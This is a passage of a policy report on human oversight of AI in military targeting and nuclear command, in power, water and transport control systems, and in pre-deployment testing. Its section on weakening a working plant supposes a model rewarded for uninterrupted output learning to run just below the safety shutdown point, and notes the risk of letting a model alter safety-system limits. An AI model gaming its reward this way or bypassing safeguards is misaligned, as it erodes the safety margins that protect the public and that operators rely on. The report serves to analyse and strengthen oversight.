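Directive 3000.09 contains no separate rule for nuclear weapons, and the commitment to human control over them comes from other documents. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a President's decision to start or end nuclear use. NSM-25's framework turned that promise into a prohibition for national security agencies, which lapsed when NSPM-11 rescinded it. The remaining source is a statute, the defence act for 2025, which includes a policy statement on human action in carrying out the President's nuclear decisions.

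The nuclear standard is stricter than the conventional one because it requires a human to act at a particular point, while the directive requires only an appropriate level of judgement. But the nuclear standard is a policy statement, with less legal force than its wording suggests. The Senate committee's draft would replace it with a ban on using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

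AI could still have a large role under that ban. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. Software that interprets radar and satellite warnings could also mislead a President who then gives an order without AI. The 2022 wording covered this risk by including actions that *inform* a decision, but the statute refers to carrying out decisions, which does not clearly cover it.

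### How people come to defer to machines

Automation bias has already contributed to deaths in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot system classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew fired, killing both men aboard the aircraft. On 2 April, another Patriot engagement killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile.

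The British board of inquiry found several causes of the Tornado's loss. The aircraft's identification transponder was probably not working, the Patriot's classification criteria were too broad, and the battery lacked its own direct links to the wider air picture. The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had covered generic threats, with little on spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later concluded that operators had learned to trust software that ran largely automatically. That made sense for a barrage of incoming missiles, but many friendly aircraft were flying over Iraq.

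Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a similar task in a 2024 experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. Confidence in AI and task difficulty also mattered. The finding suggests that a brief introductory course could make some users more credulous by removing their suspicion before they learn how the system fails.

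Holbrook and colleagues found a more worrying result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission decided which targets were hostile, then heard from an AI adviser whose answers were random. When it disagreed with them, they usually changed their decision, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70 percent to about 50 percent. However, these participants were students and online volunteers, and Horowitz and Kahn sampled the general public. Neither group had military training or faced consequences for a mistake.

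There is less research on military users, and its findings are mixed. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew becomes fully automatic in practice. Supervising such a system takes more expertise than operating a manual one because the crew must recognise the rare occasions when the machine is wrong. Paul Lushenko's 2023 survey of officers at US war colleges found that they did not trust AI-enabled weapons by default, and could support using a system more than they trusted it. Officers who report scepticism in a survey may still defer to a system when they are tired and have many alarms to handle.

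### What a reviewer adds to target screening

The value of human review depends heavily on how many false alarms the reviewer catches. Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets, and flags 90 percent of the targets and 2 percent of the other objects. That gives 90 true alarms and 198 false ones (2 percent of 9,900), so only 31 percent of the alarms are real.

A reviewer then examines all 288 alarms and keeps 95 percent of the true ones, or 85.5 on average. The table compares a careful reviewer with one who defers more often to the software.

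| | Rejects 80% of false alarms | Rejects 50% of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True targets approved | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| False targets approved | 39.6 | 99 |
| Total approved | 125.1 | 184.5 |
| Share of approved targets that are real | 68% | 46% |

Both reviewers are useful, since if every target were approved, only 31 percent of approved targets would be real. But a person has approved every target in both columns, and most of those in the second column are false. The second reviewer would also look more productive to anyone counting approvals. For 95 percent of approved targets to be real, a reviewer would have to reject nearly 98 percent of the false alarms.

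The result also depends on how rare real targets are. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects were real targets, perhaps because earlier strikes had destroyed the others, the share of the careful reviewer's approvals that were correct would drop from 68 percent to about 18 percent, with no change in anyone's skill. A team that worked well in the first week of a war could therefore be approving mostly false targets by the fifth week.

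These numbers are invented, and in a real process lawyers and commanders would also check the decision. Their checks help most when they use separate evidence. If everyone looks at the same image with the same yellow box around a truck, the second reviewer will probably repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

### Time, information and the authority to refuse

A person's approval is a real check only if that person could have reached a different decision, which takes time. Reviewing 288 alarms would take 3.6 hours at the 45 seconds per target that one officer achieved with Maven, and 9.6 hours at the earlier pace of two minutes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a statutory minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exception for time-critical defence. Five seconds, a twelfth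 of the time the Patriot crew had, might prevent a reflexive click but would not be long enough to find out whether a building had changed use.

Besides the software's conclusion, reviewers also need to see the original image, its date, any conflicting sources and the candidates the software ruled out. An expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* considers it almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its recommendation, and contrasts this with a conventional planning staff, whose many specialists check one another. But reviewers may not need to understand the system fully. An analyst who sees a recent photograph of a playground can reject the label "barracks" without knowing why the model got it wrong.

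Authority to refuse is the hardest condition to verify, because a junior officer may have the formal power to reject a target and still expect trouble for using it. An instruction reported by Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* shows how such pressure can arise. Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to a central task force. The instruction covers only defence against drones, where hesitation can be deadly, but it creates a record of refusals with no equivalent record of hasty approvals. If the department extended this practice to targeting, reviewers would have a reason to approve doubtful targets.

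The department could test all three conditions by inserting known false targets into exercises and measuring what share of them reviewers reject at different workloads. A commander who learned that the rejection rate fell from 80 to 50 percent after the hundredth alarm could shorten shifts or add staff.

### People also make mistakes without AI

Defenders of military AI reply that humans also make errors when deciding whether to use force. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. The passengers might have survived if the crew had relied more on the system's data.

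The screening example also supports this reply. An unaided analyst who found the same number of real targets and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the other 9,900 objects would approve 99 false targets, as many as the deferential reviewer. It would therefore be unfair to compare AI with a perfect human.

Even so, equal error rates would not mean equal harm. A team that makes the same proportion of mistakes but approves ten times as many targets will hit ten times as many wrong ones. Software can also repeat one mistake across every headquarters that uses it, whereas tired analysts tend to make different mistakes from one another. The reply is a good reason to measure human performance, but it does not show that a signature at the end of the process is sufficient.

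### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Campaigners and many governments want a stricter standard, which they usually call "meaningful human control". Most versions would require a person to understand the weapon and its surroundings, and to keep enough influence over each attack to prevent an unlawful one. Some supporters want a treaty that bans weapons that cannot meet the standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissued directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security problems of autonomous weapons.

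US officials have long preferred "judgment" to "control". A person who launches a homing missile cannot control it in its last seconds, but may have judged the target carefully. A strict rule on control might forbid some defensive weapons that protect crews, or exclude a guided weapon that endangers fewer civilians than an unguided bomb. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon’s Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that the United States was in the minority that declined to support an international resolution on autonomous weapons, and that it cited the need to keep its technological lead over China and Russia. This rivalry explains why Washington resists a limit, but is irrelevant to whether the limit would protect civilians.

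Both phrases are vague enough that a hurried click of approval could satisfy them. Lushenko told Small Wars Journal that human oversight is hard to define, and another expert, Tsotniashvili, observed that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems". AI agents make the problem worse because a person can hardly control each of a thousand small choices. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett doubts that existing policy settles how people can keep a real role as systems plan and carry out more steps themselves.

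Supporters of the stricter standard are right that the current one permits too much, because "appropriate" could describe either reviewer in the screening example. Replacing "judgment" with "control" would not distinguish the two reviewers. The Senate committee's list comes closer, since an inspector can check for the items on it. It includes no minimum review time or required rate for catching false targets, but if crews had to record how each target was selected, investigators could at least calculate that rate after a campaign.

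## AI in the control systems of power, water and transport

Power stations, waterworks and railways have for decades used controllers that act without human approval. A controller may, for example, adjust a pump's speed every second. Engineers accept this because they can read and test the fixed rules the controller follows. An AI model learns its rules from data, so engineers need other grounds for trusting it. How strong those grounds must be depends largely on where in the control system the model is used.

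### The Purdue model

Engineers commonly describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts computers into levels by their distance from the physical process. The table applies the model to a waterworks. The AI uses come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance by CISA, the NSA and seven other agencies.

| Level | Equipment at a waterworks | Typical use of AI |
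|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Chlorine sensors, pumps, valves | None directly, but the devices supply data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that adjust the pumps | Lightweight models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room screens and the software behind them | Early warning of equipment faults |
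| 3: site-wide supervision | A "historian", the database of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning, purchasing, email | Language models and agents for office work, and analysis of plant and office data together |

In chlorine dosing, for example, a sensor at level 0 measures the chlorine in the treated water. A controller at level 1 compares the reading with a target, called the setpoint, and adjusts the dosing pump's speed. An operator at level 2 can change the setpoint. The historian at level 3 stores the readings, and managers at levels 4 and 5 use them to order chemicals. A guarded network zone usually separates level 3 from the office computers, which are exposed to email and the internet.

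Forecasting mostly happens at level 3 and above, fault detection at levels 1 to 3, and operator advice at levels 2 and 3. Direct control happens at levels 1 and 2. But the level is only a rough guide to the danger. If a scheduling program automatically uses a demand forecast from the business network to decide which generators to start, a bad forecast could leave a city short of power, even though the forecasting model has no connection to any controller.

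### AI in use on the grid, in water and in aviation

According to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, infrastructure operators' uses of AI range from dashboards that supplement control-room software to real-time load management and, recently, groups of agents that support decisions. Six US examples illustrate this. The Santee Cooper entry draws on Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

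| Operator | What the AI does | Who takes the final action |
|---|---|---|
| Santee Cooper, a South Carolina power utility | Produces forecasts, in a partnership with Google | Planning staff |
| California's grid operator | Analyses reports of equipment outages, in a pilot announced in 2025 | Grid operators |
| Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, California | Searches the plant's technical documents | Plant staff |
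| DC Water, Washington | Marks defects in video of sewer pipes | Engineers who schedule repairs |
| South Bend, Indiana | Adjusts sewer valves during storms to prevent overflows | The software, under operators' supervision |
| Alaska Airlines | Suggests better routes for flights | Flight dispatchers, who accept or reject each one |

A person takes the final action in five of the six. The exception is South Bend, where software represents parts of the sewer network as agents that trade spare pipe capacity, and moves the valves according to those trades. This kind of AI is older than language models, and its task is narrow. The city has reported that the volume of its sewer overflows fell by about 70 percent, although it also rebuilt parts of the network in the same period.

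Five out of six is not an estimate for the whole country, because companies announce AI projects they are proud of but seldom issue a press release about a model that came built into a new controller. CISA and its partners report that vendors increasingly build AI into industrial devices, including models that predict changes in grid frequency, and that some of these devices need an internet connection to work. Nobody has published a count of how many such models act without approval.

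Most of the AI uses that utilities and officials describe publicly still don't involve directly controlling equipment. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) reports that New York utilities use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers. Energy Department officials told Federal News Network that AI helps them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another (*Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). An error in such analysis could misdirect spending but would not directly cut off power.

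The agenda for the National Academies' October 2026 workshop, *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System*, included the question of whether it is realistic to envision AI agents running the grid autonomously.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The nine agencies organised their advice under four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Owners should learn how models fail and train staff to check them, for example against a separate temperature sensor or against what they can see and hear.
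2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Before buying AI, owners should ask whether an established technology would do the job.
3. **Establish governance and assurance.** Owners should assign responsibilities, carry out audits and test in stages, from simple simulations to realistic spare equipment and only then in the working plant.
4. **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** Owners should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, record what goes in and comes out, and be able to run the plant without it.

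CISA and its partners prefer a "push" arrangement for data, in which the plant sends out a copy of its readings, ideally over a one-way link, and the cloud service has no standing access to the plant. If the service instead logs in to collect readings, an intruder who takes over the service can use the same connection. A push arrangement suits forecasts and maintenance advice, which staff can read on a separate screen. It cannot support a cloud model that operates equipment, because the model's commands would have to travel back into the plant. An owner who follows the advice strictly will therefore keep any controlling model on site, or leave control to people and conventional automation.

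The agencies also worry about what the outgoing data reveals. Network diagrams and safety documents stay useful to an attacker for years. A pressure reading is normally out of date within minutes, but a model trained on many of them may retain the pattern of a plant's activity for much longer.

The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, partly because an AI system may respond too slowly for the process it controls. A person is usually even slower, so if a process needs correction several times a second, the owner has to choose between conventional automation and a model under strict limits, such as the safety thresholds the agencies recommend.

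The agencies warn that adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the plant to fail. For example, a model might stop responding or keep sending an hour-old answer. Owners should cover these cases in their emergency procedures, explain how to bypass or replace the model, and decide in advance how badly it must perform before the plant reverts to a system without AI.

The advice on contracts covers AI that arrives inside other products. Owners should require vendors not only to disclose the AI and let operators switch it off, but also to:

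- list the product's software components and say where the model is hosted;
- report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- accept limits on using the plant's data for training;
- say whether the product works without a constant internet connection.

A large electricity company can probably get these terms, but a town with one part-time water operator mostly has to buy what its vendor sells. The off switch is more useful to that town than the other items, because the operator can use it without AI expertise or further help from the vendor.

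The guidance contains few numbers. In the agencies' example of a generator model, false alarms must be "rare", and the owner decides how rare. This is reasonable in a document for every kind of plant, but two owners could follow it and end up with very different protection. The agencies also concede that current AI standards mostly address office systems, and that nobody yet knows whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for operational technology.

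### How AI can weaken a working plant

Model drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions move away from those in the training data, even if the software has no fault. For example, if a utility replaces old pumps with quieter ones, a model trained on the sound of the old pumps may start to misjudge the new ones. Engineers can detect drift by comparing predictions with later measurements, but they sometimes have to wait for those measurements. If a model forecasts failures 30 days ahead, its owner may have to wait up to a month to learn that this week's forecasts were wrong.

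Bypassing a safety system is especially dangerous because it disables the protection against other faults. Hazardous plants normally have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, that shuts equipment down when a reading crosses a limit. An engineer might let an AI model change those limits so that it can tune the whole plant. A model rewarded for uninterrupted output might also learn to hold the pressure just below the shutdown point, which uses up the margin that the designers left for surprises. An attacker could also tamper with the model or its data. Denying the model write access to the safety system prevents it from changing the limits. Preserving the margin also requires a limit on how close to the shutdown point the plant may run.

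Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when software checks equipment often. Suppose a model checks 500 pumps every ten minutes, or 72,000 checks a day, and raises a false alarm in one check in a thousand. Operators would receive 72 false alarms a day, or one every 20 minutes. They would soon learn to dismiss alarms, and might dismiss a real one. CISA and its partners list distraction from false alarms as a cause of further human error.

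Loss of manual skill takes longer to appear. An operator who has let software run a plant for five years may no longer remember how to run it by hand, and a new operator may never have learned. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. This suggests that reverting to manual control is already a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The survey does not show that AI caused the problem, and ordinary automation and staff cuts are more likely causes.

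### A chlorine dose that no longer fits the water

An invented example shows how these problems and safeguards interact. A waterworks draws from a river and adds chlorine to kill germs. Substances in the water use up part of the chlorine, an amount that engineers call the demand. What remains is the residual, which protects the water on its way to customers:

residual = dose − demand

The plant aims for a residual of 1.0 milligram per litre. Its AI model uses the river's temperature, flow and cloudiness to estimate the demand, then sets the dose. It worked so well for three years that the plant switched off the older controller, which used to correct the dose whenever the measured residual changed.

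Then a wildfire burns the hills upstream. Rain washes dissolved organic matter into the river, which uses up chlorine without making the water noticeably cloudier. The model's training data contains no fires, and its inputs look normal, so it keeps estimating a demand of 1.5 and setting a dose of 2.5 while the true demand rises by 0.3 every hour.

| Hours after the change | True demand (mg/l) | Dose set by the model (mg/l) | Residual (mg/l) |
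|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0 |

Federal rules for plants that use surface water do not allow the disinfectant residual entering the pipes to stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. At this plant, the residual falls below 0.2 mg/L after 2 hours and 40 minutes. With no other safeguard, the plant will keep sending out poorly disinfected water until somebody notices.

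*Hard limits* block absurd outputs but not plausible ones that are wrong. If engineers had programmed the pump to keep doses between 1.5 and 4.0, the limits would make no difference here, because 2.5 is an ordinary dose. They would help if a broken sensor led the model to output a dose of 12 in normal river water. The pump would stop at 4.0 and leave a residual of 2.5, which is within the federal maximum of 4.0 as a yearly average.

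*An independent safety controller.* Now suppose a simple device with its own chlorine sensor takes over whenever the residual stays below 0.5 for ten minutes, and sets a fixed dose of 4.0. The residual reaches 0.5 after 1 hour and 40 minutes, so the device acts at 1 hour and 50 minutes. Demand is then 2.05, and the residual jumps to 1.95. If demand keeps rising at the same rate, the residual will not fall to 0.2 until 7 hours and 40 minutes after the change. The device understands nothing about wildfires, but it has given the staff almost six hours. (The calculation ignores the time that water spends in the treatment tank, which would delay every reading and correction.)

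An operator can use those hours to test the river water for its true demand and set the dose by hand. Repeating the test every hour and setting the dose 1.0 above the measured demand would keep the residual between 0.7 and 1.0. This requires someone on site who knows the test and has the supplies for it. Otherwise, the device closes the outlet as a last resort, and the town relies on its stored water until help arrives.

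The safeguards only work if they stay separate from the model. If the model and the safety device share a sensor, one fault can deprive both of accurate readings. If a manager, annoyed by occasional takeovers, lets the model lower the 0.5 threshold, the plant has created a way to bypass its safety process. An alarm that compares the expected residual with the measured one would have cost very little and given the earliest warning, since the gap was already 0.3 after the first hour.

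### The Homeland Security framework of 2024

Federal law does not require the waterworks in the example to have a separate safety controller for its AI. Until recently, the main federal attempt to set out responsibilities for AI in infrastructure was a voluntary framework that the Department of Homeland Security published in November 2024. The department had already issued safety guidelines for infrastructure owners in April 2024, as MeriTalk reported. The framework extended the advice to the owners' suppliers.

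Breaking Agent's *DHS issues cross-sector AI roles framework for critical infrastructure* summarises it as covering all sixteen sectors, five groups with different roles, and three types of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design or implementation. The wildfire example belongs to the last type. The department asked three of the groups to take on most of the practical work:

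- *Cloud and computing providers* should vet their suppliers, control access to data centres and watch for suspicious activity.
- *AI developers* should build in security from the start, test models for dangerous capabilities and likely failures, and support independent assessment of the riskiest ones.
- *Infrastructure owners and operators* should account for AI in their cybersecurity, tell the public how they use it, and monitor how models perform.

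Civil society groups and public bodies make up the other two.

Dividing the roles was useful because no single party could have prevented the failure at the waterworks. The developer knew which conditions the training data covered, while the operator knew that the hills had burned. The framework encouraged them to share this information but gave neither the right to demand it.

The framework has lost much of its institutional support. Biden's Executive Order 14110 had created an advisory board of company executives, officials and academics, which helped the department write the framework. In January 2025, the month Trump revoked that order, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The framework imposed no duties, so it could lose influence without being repealed. Companies can still use it as a checklist, but the department is unlikely to check whether they do.

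### Regulators with binding powers

Binding rules come mostly from regulators of particular sectors. Few of these rules were written for AI, but many apply to it anyway.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the high-voltage grid, which become mandatory when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards cover access to control systems, changes to software and the certification of grid operators. They largely exclude the state-regulated local lines that carry power to homes. A utility that connects an AI model to a protected control centre has to follow the standards as it would for any other software.

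Voluntary and mandatory documents can be hard to tell apart. On 1 December 2026 the Energy Department published a voluntary profile on cloud security for energy companies, which matters for AI because many models run in the cloud. *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, notes that the profile mentions NERC's mandatory security standards only once. A utility therefore cannot assume that following the profile will satisfy its auditors.

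The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stricter, long-standing rules. Only licensed operators may manipulate a reactor's controls, and a plant must assess whether a proposed change needs the commission's approval. In a 2023 plan, the commission described four levels of AI, from software that offers insight to fully autonomous systems, and expected to scrutinise the higher levels more closely. AI document search at Diablo Canyon is at the low end. A May 2025 executive order told the commission to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, so the details of these rules may be changing.

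In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the software that flies an aircraft. Developers must normally trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. This is difficult with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from a very large number of learned values and no single line of code corresponds to a requirement such as avoiding other aircraft. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA separated models that developers freeze before approval from models that keep learning in service, which are much harder to certify. Alaska Airlines' route adviser avoids most of this difficulty because it does not control the aircraft, and FAA rules make the dispatcher and the captain jointly responsible for planning the flight.

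Water regulation focuses on the quality of the water produced. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits what drinking water may contain, and the same limits apply whether a person, a simple controller or an AI model sets the chemical dose. The agency has much less control over how a plant secures its computers. In 2023 it told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states and water industry associations challenged it in court.

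States can act on their own. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's regulators launched an audit on 17 September 2026 of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI. *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) adds that utilities must report on their AI twice a year, and describes the measure as one of the first of its kind in the country. The requirement doesn't restrict how utilities use AI, but regulators can hardly set sensible limits before they know what utilities are running.

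### What GAO found, and what has happened since

The federal government has also struggled to identify where the risks are. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the first round of yearly AI risk assessments that Executive Order 14110 required from the agencies responsible for each sector. The 17 assessments covered the sixteen sectors and one subsector.

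All 17 AI risk assessments identified uses of AI. According to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government’s AI risk assessments, watchdog says*, sixteen considered potential risks, but none measured both how likely a failure was and how much harm it would do. Ten did not address how to reduce the risks, and the other seven did so only partly.

An agency needs to measure both the likelihood and the cost of AI failures to set priorities. Suppose one failure has a 10 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $1 million, while another has a 0.1 percent chance and would cost $1 billion. The expected yearly losses are $100,000 and $1 million, respectively. An agency that looked only at likelihood would start with the first failure, even though its expected loss is one-tenth as large.

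The sector agencies had reasonable excuses, because they had only 90 days for the work and the Department of Homeland Security's instructions left out some necessary steps. The department issued a better template in August 2024, but it still did not fully cover the likelihood of a risk. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to close the remaining gaps quickly.

In February 2026 the recommendation was still open. The department told auditors it had paused work under the 2024 infrastructure memorandum, NSM-22, while the administration reviewed federal preparedness policy. The department estimated it would finish by 31 March 2027, more than two years after agreeing to act "expeditiously". The requirement for yearly assessments had lapsed with the Biden order. The August 2024 template is therefore the main documented improvement, and it predates GAO's report. In a separate letter on priorities,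 GAO found that CISA also lacked guidance for sector agencies on updating their wider security plans.

### NIST's profile and the sharing of warnings

NIST is working on more detailed advice. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced that NIST would write a critical infrastructure profile for its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that build or use AI. The profile is supposed to help operators turn a vague wish for trustworthy AI into requirements that they can give a supplier. It will cover predictable behaviour, failing safely and "graceful degradation", which means a system loses performance gradually and warns its supervisors instead of stopping without notice. One example in the note is a plant monitoring system that checks whether conditions have moved outside the range in which engineers verified the system. Such a check might have detected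 the wildfire, provided it measured something the fire had changed.

The concept note is an early step, and at the end of September NIST's page for its AI programme advertised no draft of the infrastructure profile, though it did advertise a draft framework for evaluating AI systems. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft revision of its main guide to the subject, is further along, and its comment period closed on 30 November. The revision adds water systems, freight rail and ships, but the announced list of changes has no separate item on AI. NIST, the NSA and CISA have also released ten practices for preparing for AI incidents. *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT*, a commentary by the security vendor Nozomi Networks, relates these practices to industrial sites, where owners would first need to inventory their AI.

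Information sharing and analysis centres can warn plants about faults discovered too recently to appear in written advice. Many sectors have one, such as WaterISAC, and the AI Action Plan proposed one for AI, which the Department of Homeland Security would lead. If the waterworks reported its wildfire problem to such a centre, other towns with the same dosing product could check their settings before the next fire.

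A year later, in August, ARI (2026) was still calling for information-sharing mechanisms, along with the designation of AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The White House's Gold Eagle clearinghouse now circulates software flaws that AI has found, but a dosing model can misjudge river conditions without having a software flaw to report. Public announcements about the White House's new AI task force have not mentioned CISA, and experts told Geller (2026) that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA has spent years building relationships with those operators, and a company is more likely to report an embarrassing failure to officials it already knows.

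### Voluntary guidance and binding rules

The best argument for voluntary guidance is that infrastructure varies widely. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and a rule written for Los Angeles could overwhelm a village. Agencies can also revise guidance in months, while a regulation may take years and be outdated by the time it takes effect. Strict rules may also discourage useful AI. If a model that detects failing transformers needs a long approval process, a utility may keep its old inspection schedule and miss more failures. Binding standards already cover the most important outcomes, such as clean water and a stable grid.

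One argument for binding rules is that utilities have a weak incentive to buy independent safety controllers. The utility pays for the controller now, while customers would bear much of the harm from an accident that may never happen. Voluntary guidance also produces no record of who follows it. The joint guidance has been available for a year, and there is no public figure for how many owners have adopted any part of it. Binding rules would also help small utilities bargain with vendors, who would have to provide an off switch to every customer.

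Rules about outcomes protect people less than they appear to. The chlorine standard would penalise the waterworks after it had sent out unsafe water, but would not have made it install the device that prevented this. When failures are rare and severe, a regulator may see no violations for years and conclude that everything is in order.

Timing strengthens the case for rules. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that AI is spreading through infrastructure faster than owners can safeguard it, and that people will have fewer chances to intervene as it replaces staff. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still have. Control equipment often stays in service for decades, so a plant that installs AI without a separate safety controller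 may operate without one for a long time. The comparison supports acting early, though early action could also mean funding or purchasing conditions.

*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by an industry group called the OT Cyber Coalition, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. They include stronger security requirements for products and more funding for operators that lack resources, according to The IT Nerd. The group's members sell security products and would gain from both, but the group is right that lack of money can keep a small operator, such as a village, from complying with security rules.

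Regulation and voluntary guidance can cover different uses of AI. Sledjeski's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure*, a paper from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, considers how to decide which risks to address first if Congress chooses to regulate. One sensible way to separate the uses is by whether a model can adjust equipment without a person's approval. For models that can, a regulator could require a separate safety controller, regular drills in manual operation and a report every time control is taken from the model. Forecasts, document searches and maintenance advice could stay under voluntary guidance, except where another program acts on them automatically.

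Such a rule would cover only one of the six deployments in the table above, but it might also cover many devices that vendors have sold with AI built in. New York's twice-yearly reports could provide the first reliable count if the regulators ask utilities which of their models can act without approval.

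## Testing before use, and the argument for fielding sooner

Anyone deciding whether an AI model may adjust a valve or nominate a target needs to know how often it gets that job wrong. Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) produces this evidence. Verification checks a system against its written specification, while validation checks whether it suits its actual use, which the specification may describe badly. The Department of Defense has detailed TEVV methods but fewer people to apply them than in early 2025. Its January 2026 AI strategy lists testing among the obstacles to fast adoption.

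### What the tests have to show

Suppose a transport unit wants a language model to read incoming field reports and warn a duty officer of danger on a convoy's route. The worst failure is a missed warning. CDAO (2024) divides AI testing into four kinds, which the table applies to this example.

| Kind of test | Question about the convoy model | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does it find the dangerous reports in a set it has never seen? | Whether it works with live reports |
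| Systems integration | Do reports reach it complete and on time, and do its warnings reach the screen? | Whether the officer acts on them |
| Human-systems integration | Does a tired officer notice true warnings and reject false ones? | Whether this holds under fire |
| Operational | Does a unit with the model lose fewer vehicles in a realistic exercise than a unit without it? | Whether the enemy changes tactics |

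Courtney explains that the department's manual on testing AI-enabled systems requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. This is hard to confirm for a commercial frontier model, because vendors train on enormous amounts of text and seldom publish a full list of it. The unit's own unpublished reports are therefore better test material than anything on the internet.

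Frontier models are also harder to test because they have no single use. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Pentagon's research and engineering office (USD(R&E)), acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. Testers can make the problem manageable by first specifying the mission, including the model's instructions, data, tools and users. The results then apply only to that mission. If the duty officer starts using the convoy model to draft orders, there is no test evidence for that use.

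The services disagree on how much test evidence is enough. Courtney found that each sets its own sample sizes and statistical methods, even for similar systems at similar risk. The manual also does not require a formal round of test attacks on the model, so a system could pass every required test and still be easy to manipulate.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counts 54 benchmarking studies of language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2 percent concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biosecurity. A programme manager looking for a benchmark on convoy reports, for example, would probably not find one.

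A model's score on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, models invented answers up to 94 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a spread that wide makes an overall accuracy figure nearly useless to the transport unit.

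Averages also hide the errors that do the most damage. If the convoy model classifies 990 of 1,000 reports correctly, it scores 99 percent. But if only 20 of the reports mention roadside bombs and all ten errors are among them, it misclassifies half of the bomb reports.

Benchmarks are still an inexpensive way to reject weak models early, but the department has few of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* finds no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for the department's open-ended uses of AI. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department relies on figures from vendors, who have an interest in good results. Kane and Chaudhry want independent laboratories to compare models with human analysts on classified data, and to repeat the comparison for every new version.

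### How many clean trials it takes

Once testers have realistic cases, they need enough of them. Let *p* be the chance that the model fails on any one case. The chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for *p*, testers look for the value at which a clean record would be only 5 percent likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

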